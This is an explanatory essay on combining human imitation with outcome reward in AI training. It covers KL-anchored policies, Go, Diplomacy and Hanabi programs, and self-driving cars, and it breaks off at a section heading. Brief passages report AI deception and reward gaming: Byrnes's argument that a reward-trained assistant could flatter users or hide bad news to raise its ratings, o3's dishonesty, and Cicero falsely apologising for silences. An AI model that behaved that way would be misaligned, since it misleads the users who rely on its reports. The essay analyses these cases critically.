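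Low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that without it, a perfect imitator cannot beat the best of its experts if they all contribute equally to every situation, because its average result is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature to nearly zero raised the weakest network's estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent on average. Much of the gain came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if the vote mostly removes occasional blunders.

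A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. The researchers measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found the least variety in the data with the 1,500 limit. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles an erratic player rated 1,500, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble an erratic one rated 2,000. Three sets of games are weak evidence for this explanation, but it fits the Maia results, where copying also helped most at the lowest ratings.

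Later work identified ways to outperform individual experts even when they share mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. The models outperformed their sources in three ways:

- **Cancelling out errors.** Each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the false answers were scattered and the true ones agreed.
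- **Relying on specialists.** Experts wrote more often about subjects they knew well. With enough experts, a model came close to perfect accuracy even when each knew only 1 per cent of the facts.
- **Combining knowledge.** Some questions required two facts that no single expert knew. The model answered 34 per cent of these correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step.

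A system trained to imitate people can therefore outperform the average person it copies, and even the best one. But in all these experiments, the necessary knowledge was already somewhere in the data. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Learning from results

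Outcome reward lets a system learn from actions that no person demonstrated. Li and colleagues give a formula that makes the comparison with imitation easy. Both methods adjust the policy π to increase the average of

*w*(*s*, *a*) × log π(*a* | *s*)

where *s* is a situation, *a* an action and *w* a weight. In imitation, the situations and actions come from the expert and the weight is always 1. In training on outcomes, they come from the system's own attempts, and the weight is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the system's usual result from that situation. If a chess program usually wins 60 per cent of games from some position and a new move wins 70 per cent, the move has an advantage of 0.1 and becomes more likely. A move that wins 50 per cent becomes less likely.

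Outcome reward is a sparse signal. A software agent may take dozens of steps and receive a single 1 or 0 at the end, depending on whether its program passes the tests. Training has to identify which steps helped by using many attempts. If every attempt at a task fails, the results are all the same and the agent learns nothing. For their comparison with outcome reward, Li and colleagues used 293 tasks from a set chosen to be moderately difficult, so that some attempts would succeed and others fail.

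In games, self-play solves part of this problem by supplying an opponent of equal strength, so both wins and losses occur. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero showed that self-play needs no human examples. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a policy that no opponent beats on average. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that this guarantee disappears when players must cooperate, because there may be countless workable conventions, of which people use only a few. For example, two programs that learned to communicate by self-play would almost certainly not end up using English.

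A reward that leaves out something people care about creates a similar problem. If two policies earn the same reward, training does not favour the one people would choose. If the less acceptable policy earns slightly more, training favours it, and does so more reliably as the system improves. This is why the simulated cars rewarded only for safe arrival learned to rush and swerve. A language tutor rewarded for exam marks may drill a student on old papers until the student can pass the exam but still can't hold a conversation. The developer can add a penalty for each fault, but only for the faults they think of.

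Human examples reflect many unstated requirements. A record of ordinary driving, for example, shows cars travelling forwards, in lane and at a comfortable distance from one another.

### The case for leaving human data behind

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, argue that human data will hold AI back. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they say that data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and that human data does not contain new theorems or technologies. They suggest that a system trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got beyond that way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do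 the same.

Many language models learn from people who rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton also argue that this puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer rewards that measure consequences. For example, a cake recipe would be rated by someone who has eaten the cake, rather than by an expert who prejudges it from reading the recipe.

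"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as its main recent example. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond its examples, but weaker evidence that a system can do without them, since AlphaProof began with them. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a proof checker tests exactly what the mathematician wants to know, and no sensor does this for a person's health or education.

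Silver and Sutton recognise this difficulty and propose a reward that adapts to the user. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, a neural network would turn that goal into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the score over time, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future systems will probably be more like programs that learn from reward than like today's language models. He disputes that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such systems obey people or care about their welfare. A system can manipulate user satisfaction. A fitness assistant could raise its score by flattering the user, hiding bad news or pressing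 for a better rating, and a more capable system would have more ways to do so.

One answer is that a system too weak to manipulate anyone will be penalised for trying, and may learn honest habits before it grows stronger. In the discussion of the post, Byrnes expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model with ordinary feedback, much as they correct wrong answers. But he added that he, like Silver and Sutton, was thinking of future systems in which reward plays a much larger part than it did in o3. The disagreement is about whether good behaviour learned under supervision would survive in a system that can outwit its supervisors. AlphaProof provides no evidence on this, because flattery cannot change a proof checker's result.

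Both men have since put the idea into practice. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains systems from reward with no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

### Rewarding results while staying close to people

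A developer can also train on results and charge the system for departing from human behaviour. The developer first trains an anchor policy by imitation, then looks for the policy that maximises

expected value − λ × KL penalty

The number λ (lambda) sets the price of being different. If the anchor gives action *a* the probability τ(*a*) and the new policy gives it π(*a*), the KL penalty is

Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

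summed over all possible actions. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and grows as the new policy favours actions that the anchor considers unlikely.

The best policy has a simple form. Let *Q*(*a*) be the value of an action, such as the chance of winning after a chess move. Now imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. The effect on the total depends on the difference between the two actions in the quantity

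*Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

If this quantity were higher for one action than for another, shifting probability towards it would improve the total. At the best policy no shift can help, so the quantity must equal the same constant *c* for every action. Rearranging gives log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) = (*Q*(*a*) − *c*)/λ, and therefore

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, divide each result by the sum of them all.

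A chess position might have three reasonable moves. People play the usual move 90 per cent of the time, an uncommon one 9.9 per cent and a rare one 0.1 per cent. The moves' chances of winning are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. At λ = 0.1, the usual move has a weight of 0.900 × e⁵ ≈ 133.6, the uncommon move 0.099 × e⁶ ≈ 39.9 and the rare move 0.001 × e⁹ ≈ 8.1. The weights total 181.6, so the rare move has a probability of 8.1/181.6, or about 4.5 per cent. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

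| Policy | Usual move | Uncommon move | Rare move | Chance of winning | KL penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human anchor | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 51.0% | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 89.0% | 10.8% | 0.15% | 51.1% | 0.001 |
| λ = 0.1 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 54.0% | 0.20 |
| λ = 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 89.8% | 6.84 |

At λ = 1 the program plays almost exactly like a person and almost never chooses a rare move that nearly always wins. At λ = 0.03 it plays that move almost every time. The change is abrupt because λ appears inside an exponential. People choose the usual move 900 times as often as the rare one, so the program becomes more likely to play the rare move only when the difference in value exceeds λ × log 900, or about 6.8λ. The difference here is 0.4, so the two moves are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.059.

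If an action has zero probability under the anchor, its probability stays at zero however valuable it is. The anchor then acts as a ceiling on behaviour that no choice of λ can remove.

### Choosing λ

The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, because if the developer doubles every reward, λ must also double to keep the policy the same. It also depends on how far the developer trusts the value estimates, which are often least reliable for actions that people rarely take. Suppose the rare chess move wins only 20 per cent of the time, not the estimated 90 per cent. At λ = 0.1 the program still wins 50.9 per cent of its games, hardly less than the human average, but at λ = 0.03 it wins only 20.2 per cent.

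Developers can try several settings and measure both the system's results and how closely it resembles people on decisions it did not see in training. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay* did this by adding search to the Maia chess networks. One setting of the search serves as λ, and high values keep the program close to Maia's choices. Maia alone matched the moves of players rated 1,900 to 1,999 in 53.2 per cent of positions. Adding some search raised this to 54.3 per cent, probably because strong players also look ahead. Lowering the setting further reduced the match to 52.4 per cent. For players rated around 1,100, the best setting was much higher, and the lowest one cut the match from 51.1 to 47.4 per cent.

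If λ is too high, the system repeats human errors and scores little better than the anchor. If λ is too low, the system's decisions match human ones less and less, and it often takes actions that experts find baffling. It is more worrying when the training reward rises but results on independent tests don't improve, since this suggests that the system is exploiting mistakes in the reward.

A single value of λ may not suit everyone the system deals with. The Diplomacy program Diplodocus got better results by drawing λ at random from a range, which allowed for differences in how closely other players follow convention.

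The direction of the penalty also matters. The version above mainly penalizes a policy for doing things that the anchor almost never does. Swapping π and τ penalizes it for neglecting things that the anchor does often. Konuk and colleagues use the version above to steer a student language-model agent away from serious mistakes, and the swapped version to teach it recovery actions that it would rarely try by itself.

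### The same penalty in language models

Developers of chatbots commonly use this penalty when they train on human preferences. They start with a model that has already learned from text and from examples of good answers, and keep a frozen copy as the anchor. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The chatbot then writes answers of its own and receives

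reward − λ × log(π(answer)/τ(answer))

for each one. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the program can calculate the penalty piece by piece as the chatbot writes. Averaged over many answers, it equals the KL penalty in the chess example.

The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. Without the penalty, the chatbot may produce strange or repetitive text that scores highly but that no reader would want. A small λ gives little protection. At λ = 0.1, if one answer scores one point higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

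The penalty can also serve purposes other than keeping a system human-like. AlphaStar's developers used one during self-play to help the program explore and keep a variety of strategies. Li and colleagues treat it as optional in their general formula for training language models. For a chatbot, the penalty compares the model with an earlier version of itself, which may have learned partly from text written by other models. A low penalty then shows that training has changed the chatbot little, but not that it behaves like a person.

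## Games: superhuman play, with and against people

Developers of game-playing programs have trained them on almost every mixture of human examples and outcome reward, and the final score shows how strong each program is. Results differ sharply between games where a program only has to beat people and games where it also has to work with them.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

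DeepMind first trained one of AlphaGo's networks to predict the moves of skilled human players. It then improved a copy through self-play, using the results of the games, and used those games to train another network to estimate who was winning. During a match, the human-trained network suggested moves to examine, and the program looked ahead to see where they led.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver recalls that players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with DeepMind colleagues in London, recalls that they spent the next hour or two discussing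 what the program's plan could be. The stone later became part of a pattern in the centre that helped AlphaGo win.

The network trained on human games had estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated people, or one heavily penalized for departing from human play, would almost never have chosen it. In AlphaGo, the low probability made the search less likely to explore the move but did not rule it out, because the program used human examples to guide where it searched first and then chose its move using estimates of the result.

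AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned without human examples, starting from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted about half of professional players' moves, slightly fewer than a comparable network trained on human games, but it played much better.

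A match of about half is high for a program that had never seen a human game. Silver says AlphaGo Zero rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them during further training in favour of sequences that nobody knew. The program therefore arrived at much of human Go through self-play, and its strength came partly from replacing the rest.

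### What players learned from the programs

Professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and use them in top-level games. Dharna and colleagues also cite Shin and colleagues (2023), who used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared, and players made more moves not seen in earlier games. This comparison cannot show whether the improvement came from deeper understanding or memorised sequences.

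Poker players learned something similar from Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017 at a two-player form of Texas Hold'em. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. Strong players had long avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad play. After watching Libratus use them well, the professionals said they would use them too, and overbets became much more common in high-stakes games.

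An AI system can therefore raise the human baseline it is measured against. A baseline set by the Go professionals of 2015 would understate how well professionals play now.

### Superhuman programs that fall for a simple trick

A program can, on average, play far better than people and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internals. It learned only from its own moves in each game, so its training rewarded beating KataGo rather than playing Go well in general.

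The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. They then trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring and captured all of it at once. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

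This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one step of the program's search, and KataGo at that setting is much stronger than the best human players. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

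KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but human amateurs easily beat the adversary, so no single ranking by strength can describe all these results. An Elo rating averages over the opponents a player usually meets, so it does not predict losses to an unusual opponent who has found a weak spot.

People can use this strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

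### How far the defences have come

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that contained these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it recovered to a 47 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

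In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others, and new attackers beat all three. For one of the new defences, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, to test whether the old network's focus on small areas of the board caused the blindness to large rings.

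| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version, new kind of trick | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
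| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new kind of trick, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from taking a stone back. The other attacks all used rings, with variations that people found hardly any harder to handle. A beginner who has learned to watch for rings can recognise a larger one or one with a different shape inside, but KataGo's training did not carry over in this way.

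The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. The separately trained attacker stalled at a 4 per cent win rate once KataGo searched more deeply, whereas the original adversary had moved quickly from weak settings to strong ones. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. They suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually produce a Go program that nobody can trick.

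One of their tests used people as a floor. They called a program "human robust" if no opponent could lead it into a game-losing blunder that a human would not make. None of the 2024 programs met this standard, although they played at or above the level of the best humans in ordinary games. A developer who wants a system to be "at least as good as a person" therefore has to say whether this means its average result or its worst mistakes.

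These failures matter less to someone who uses KataGo to review their own games, because ordinary players do not train a program to exploit it. But years of good performance in normal use had not revealed the weaknesses. Hobbyists and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them before.

### Why self-play works against people but not always with them

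The Go attacks seem to contradict the mathematical guarantee for self-play in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The policy that no opponent can beat on average is part of an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is to choose each option at random one-third of the time, which makes the average result a draw whatever the opponent does.

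Go is too complicated for a program to calculate an equilibrium, so training only approaches one, and mainly in positions that come up during play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing a single opponent with the same strength and way of thinking discourages exploration. For example, a program won't learn to defend a large ring of stones if the copy it trains against never tries to capture one.

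Self-play is a sensible method for Go because an equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent. The program does not need to know how people play. If there are several equilibria, the program can learn any of them, since each guarantees the same result.

In cooperative games, it matters which equilibrium a program learns. Suppose two partners in a card game may exchange only simple hints, and a hint about a card could mean either "play this" or "keep this". Both meanings work equally well if the partners agree. A program that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one meaning, interpret every hint correctly and have nothing left to improve. If people use the other meaning, the program will misread every hint they give.

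With ten kinds of hint, each with two equally good meanings, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible codes. A program that picked one at random would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of matching the code that people use. More self-play would not improve those odds, because the program can't infer people's code from the rules or the score. It has to learn the code from people or avoid relying on arbitrary codes.

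This problem arises when a program has to coordinate with someone who did not learn alongside it. Some games with teammates or several players do not require that. OpenAI Five's teammates in Dota 2 were copies of itself, so the team could act like a single player. Self-play has also produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players mostly compete with one another.

### Diplomacy without human data

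Diplomacy allows a direct test of this explanation because it has both a two-player and a seven-player version. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support an attack by another unit, even another player's, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the attacking unit's order. In "no-press" Diplomacy the players cannot talk, so they must guess each other's plans from the moves on the board.

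Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA for both versions entirely through self-play. In the two-player version, which pits France against Austria, they invited several top players to practise against DORA as much as they liked and then play official games. DORA scored 87 per cent over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a statistical adjustment for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, which players consider the harder side. Like KataGo, it had exploitable weaknesses, and a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90 per cent of their games.

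The results were different in the seven-player game. If no player ends with a majority of the supply centres, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Seven equally good players would each average one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent. When Bakhtin and colleagues played one copy of DORA against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, DORA averaged 11.0 per cent. Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitated people, it averaged 22.8 per cent.

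When the researchers reversed the arrangement and put one SearchBot among six DORAs, it scored only 1.1 per cent. Each program did badly as an outsider in a group that shared different expectations, so DORA's low score did not simply mean it was a bad player.

The clearest evidence came from training DORA twice with the same method but different random starting points. One copy from the first run scored 7.5 per cent among six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2 per cent among six from the first. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain these low scores, since both runs used the same method. The two runs had probably learned different conventions, so copies from one cooperated poorly with copies from the other.

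The researchers trained another program from networks that had learned from human games, and kept using the human-trained network to suggest moves throughout its self-play training. It scored 36.3 per cent among six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's result. But it scored only 3.2 per cent among six DORAs, so the human data had made it compatible with programs that play like people but not with every capable player.

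### Diplomacy with a human anchor

The program Diplodocus took this approach further by using a human anchor policy, with a range of penalties for departing from it, throughout self-play. During a game, it applies a similar range when it predicts the other players' moves. For its own moves, it uses the weakest penalty except on the first turn, so human habits barely restrain it. It can therefore look for its own best move while assuming that the other six players behave roughly like humans.

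*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew a program was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour rather than by result, to reduce the temptation to cheat by colluding.

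Four programs played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus, named High and Low for the strength of the penalty in training. The third, BRBot, had learned the best response to a policy that imitates people, and the fourth was DORA. The table ranks them by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Player | Place by Elo | Average score, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
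| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Best-placed human | 2 | 25% ± 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 |

The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, almost three times its standard error of 5 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gap between Diplodocus-High and the best-placed human is only 2 points and could easily be luck. The researchers accept that the tournament shows only that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level in this group, not that it is better than the best people. The tournament was also flawed because a contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

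Three expert players reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two thought Diplodocus-Low was the strongest, but the third called it "very weak" and said it abandoned its own position for questionable adventures. One expert wrote that DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do," for example by repeatedly expecting a neighbour not to attack.

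These adventures were sometimes very effective. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player whom Dharna and colleagues interviewed, describes how Diplodocus played Germany, normally a land power, by building mainly fleets. Fleets could do little to defend Germany against France, but most French players did not see a fleet-based Germany as a threat and left it alone. In another game, Diplodocus gave up all of England, where it built its units, but later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position.

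Training with an anchor had therefore still produced an alien policy, one that depended on good predictions of how people would react. Zijlstra has copied some of the program's ideas, such as retreating to areas that are easy to defend, but he still won't play its full German opening. Diplodocus learned to maximise its average score, and he suspects the opening would improve his, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in.

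Systems that learn from people can also pick up their less attractive habits. Meta, which built Diplodocus, also built Cicero for the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. The developers designed Cicero's messages to match its real plans, so it generally did not lie about them. Zijlstra noticed that Cicero stopped writing when honesty would have hurt its position. On the next turn, it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. He thinks it picked this up from human games, where players say the same thing after a silence. Many players forgave it and kept cooperating.

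### Hanabi: choosing a partner

Diplomacy players ultimately compete with each other, whereas players of the card game Hanabi are all on the same side. They try to build five coloured stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. They learn about their own cards through a limited supply of hints, such as which ones are red, and may not communicate in any other way.

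Many programs score close to 25 when playing with a copy of themselves by developing private codes, but they score much lower with people. In 2021 researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people play with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based partly on human conventions, and with Other-Play, a leading program that had learned through self-play. Other-Play's training was supposed to discourage arbitrary codes. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and generally viewed Other-Play negatively.

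That study compared only one program of each type, so it could not show whether people would dislike every learned partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with 241 people and eight programs. Each person played four games with one program and four with another, then rated them on teamwork, trust and predictability. The first game with each program was practice and did not count.

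Some of the best-rated partners were programs trained with a method called off-belief learning. At the first level, the program treats each hint only as information about the cards and does not assume that its partner follows any code. At the second level, it assumes that its partner plays like the first-level program, and so on. Any conventions that develop therefore start from the plain meaning of the hints, which probably makes them easier for a person to work out. The method requires no human examples, so avoiding arbitrary conventions can be an alternative to learning the ones that people use.

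SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings this time. Siu and colleagues say that this result largely agrees with the earlier work, but it is hard to reconcile with the clear preference for SmartBot in 2021. The preference for rule-based partners now seems to reflect the particular programs tested rather than learned programs as a group.

The 2025 study also tested whether people simply like partners that help them score. Although participants earned an extra dollar for each point in their average score, the correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was only 0.20, excluding a program that moved at random. Differences in score thus accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. A program's scores with unrelated programs had no significant correlation with its ratings, so other programs are a poor substitute for people when a developer is testing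 a partner.

People disliked moves that looked irrational, such as discarding a card that the program's information already showed to be playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that if such discards became one percentage point more common, the rating would fall by 9 points on a scale of up to 35. This estimate goes beyond the data, because none of the tested programs except the random one made this mistake on more than about 0.5 per cent of moves. It is also based on a correlation, and programs that make this mistake may have other faults that lower their ratings.

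Stronger evidence came from a button that participants could press when their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses made after the program played a card, 43 per cent followed an attempt to play a card that it should have identified as unplayable.

Siu and colleagues connect this to AlphaGo's move 37. People mistook a brilliant move for a blunder, which did AlphaGo no harm and may even have helped it. In a cooperative game, a partner who makes the same mistake may stop trusting the program and start working around it, which could do more harm than the move does good. They suggest either training the program to avoid moves that look like mistakes or explaining such moves to people beforehand.

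A learned partner can do badly when its training was too narrow. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play Hanabi with another person, a rule-based program and a learned program. The students found out what kind of partner they had only after playing. On a six-point scale of cooperativity, they gave people 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the learned program 2.4. But the learned program had trained with only one partner, the same rule-based program that the students played with, so the result is weak evidence about learned partners with better preparation.

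### Modelling one person to play with others

A developer can also use human data to build a practice partner. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, built one from only 376 of his own decisions in Hanabi. The program, Cyclone, scores each possible action on 12 factors, such as whether a card is playable or safe to discard, by multiplying the probability of each by a weight and adding the results. If playing a good card has a weight of 1 and discarding a safe card has a weight of 0.1, playing a card with a 50 per cent chance of being playable scores 0.5. Discarding a card that is certainly safe scores only 0.1, so the program plays the uncertain card.

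Kantack first adjusted the weights until the program matched his own choice in 64.2 per cent of the recorded positions. He then kept this imitation fixed and tuned a second version to score as highly as possible with it as a partner. The second version could depart from his style wherever this helped the team. Cyclone learned, among other things, to give up on cards that the team would probably never play. People often protect a 5 because discarding it lowers the maximum possible score, even when they have little hope of reaching that maximum.

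In a Hanabi contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people who had never played with Cyclone each played two games with seven different programs. Cyclone, which had been prepared with a model of only one person, came first with an average of 16.5 points, about 4 ahead of an off-belief program. Pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website average about 17. The contest was small, and a different group of players might have had different habits.

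The 2025 study could not include programs that imitate people, because their developers had not released them. As a result, nobody has compared Cyclone's approach with the best-rated off-belief programs in a large group of people.

### Likeness as part of the goal

In Diplomacy and Hanabi, human data is useful mainly for helping programs win. In other designs, human behaviour is part of the goal. The Maia chess networks, for example, succeed when they predict the moves a person will make, including mistakes.

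McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine of these networks, one for each 100-point rating band, on 12 million games each. They left out the fastest games and any moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when players choose in a hurry. Comparing the networks' predictions gives a coach information that a superhuman engine cannot.

Suppose a strong engine finds the best move in two positions that a player rated 1,100 got wrong. In the first position, the Maia networks predict that 20 per cent of players rated 1,100 and 70 per cent of those rated 1,900 would find the best move. In the second, they predict 2 per cent at every level. The first move is a good subject for a lesson, because improving players evidently learn to find it. The second may depend on calculations that hardly any amateur can make. Maia therefore adds a reference point for what people at each level can manage to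 the engine's standard of good play.

The developers trained the nine networks separately, so the networks' predictions do not always change smoothly from one level to the next. The networks might predict that players rated 1,300 find a move, players rated 1,400 miss it and players rated 1,500 find it. A later version, Maia-2, uses a single network that takes both players' ratings into account, partly to make predictions more consistent across levels.

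Gran Turismo Sophy had to achieve superhuman results while behaving acceptably towards other drivers. Sony AI trained it to race in *Gran Turismo*, a realistic driving game, mainly by rewarding progress around the track. A program trained only for speed might push other cars off the road. Racing drivers expect one another to leave room and avoid causing collisions, but the written rules are vague, and human stewards decide who was at fault.

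The developers could not turn these judgements into an exact formula. They penalised Sophy for every collision it was involved in, whoever caused it, and added penalties for contact that stewards would probably consider unfair. This was cautious, but a driver who fears all contact may give way too easily and lose races.

Training only against equally skilled copies caused another problem. Sophy could learn to follow closely because its copies braked at the last possible moment. A person might brake earlier, and Sophy would then hit the car from behind and receive the penalty. Unlike a weak move in Go or chess, a driver's mistake can hurt the opponent too. Sony AI therefore had Sophy train against a mixture of opponents, including earlier versions of itself and the game's slower built-in drivers.

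In July 2021, Sophy set faster times than leading human drivers when it drove alone, but it lost the team event by 86 points to 70. Sony AI then changed the training, including the mixture of opponents, and Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 points to 52. Human performance was a floor for Sophy's speed, but Sophy also had to meet people's expectations of how to drive around others, which limited how it could use that speed.

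## How closely a self-driving car should drive like a person

Unlike the people who raced against Gran Turismo Sophy, the people around a self-driving car on a public road did not choose to interact with it. They predict what it will do from their experience of other drivers, so it can cause trouble by braking or waiting where a person would not, even if it obeys the law and hits nothing.

### When the driver behind guesses wrong

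Suppose two cars travel at 30 miles per hour, one second apart, and can brake equally hard. If the front car brakes, the car behind stops in time only if its driver reacts within that second. A driver who has seen the reason for braking may react in 0.8 seconds, but one who sees no reason to stop may take 1.5 seconds and would need about 7 metres more space. That driver was following too closely, but would have avoided the crash if the braking had been easier to predict.

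*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the example of an automated car that is hit from behind after braking hard for a pedestrian who moved unexpectedly. Braking is the right decision, and a careful person would do the same. The avoidable crashes are those in which the car brakes for something harmless, such as a drifting plastic bag.

A self-driving car that avoids a small risk by waiting too long can lead other people to take a larger one. A regular Waymo passenger told the *Wall Street Journal* that her car once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture. Drivers stuck behind a waiting car may pull into the oncoming lane to get round it.

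### Evidence from rear-end crashes

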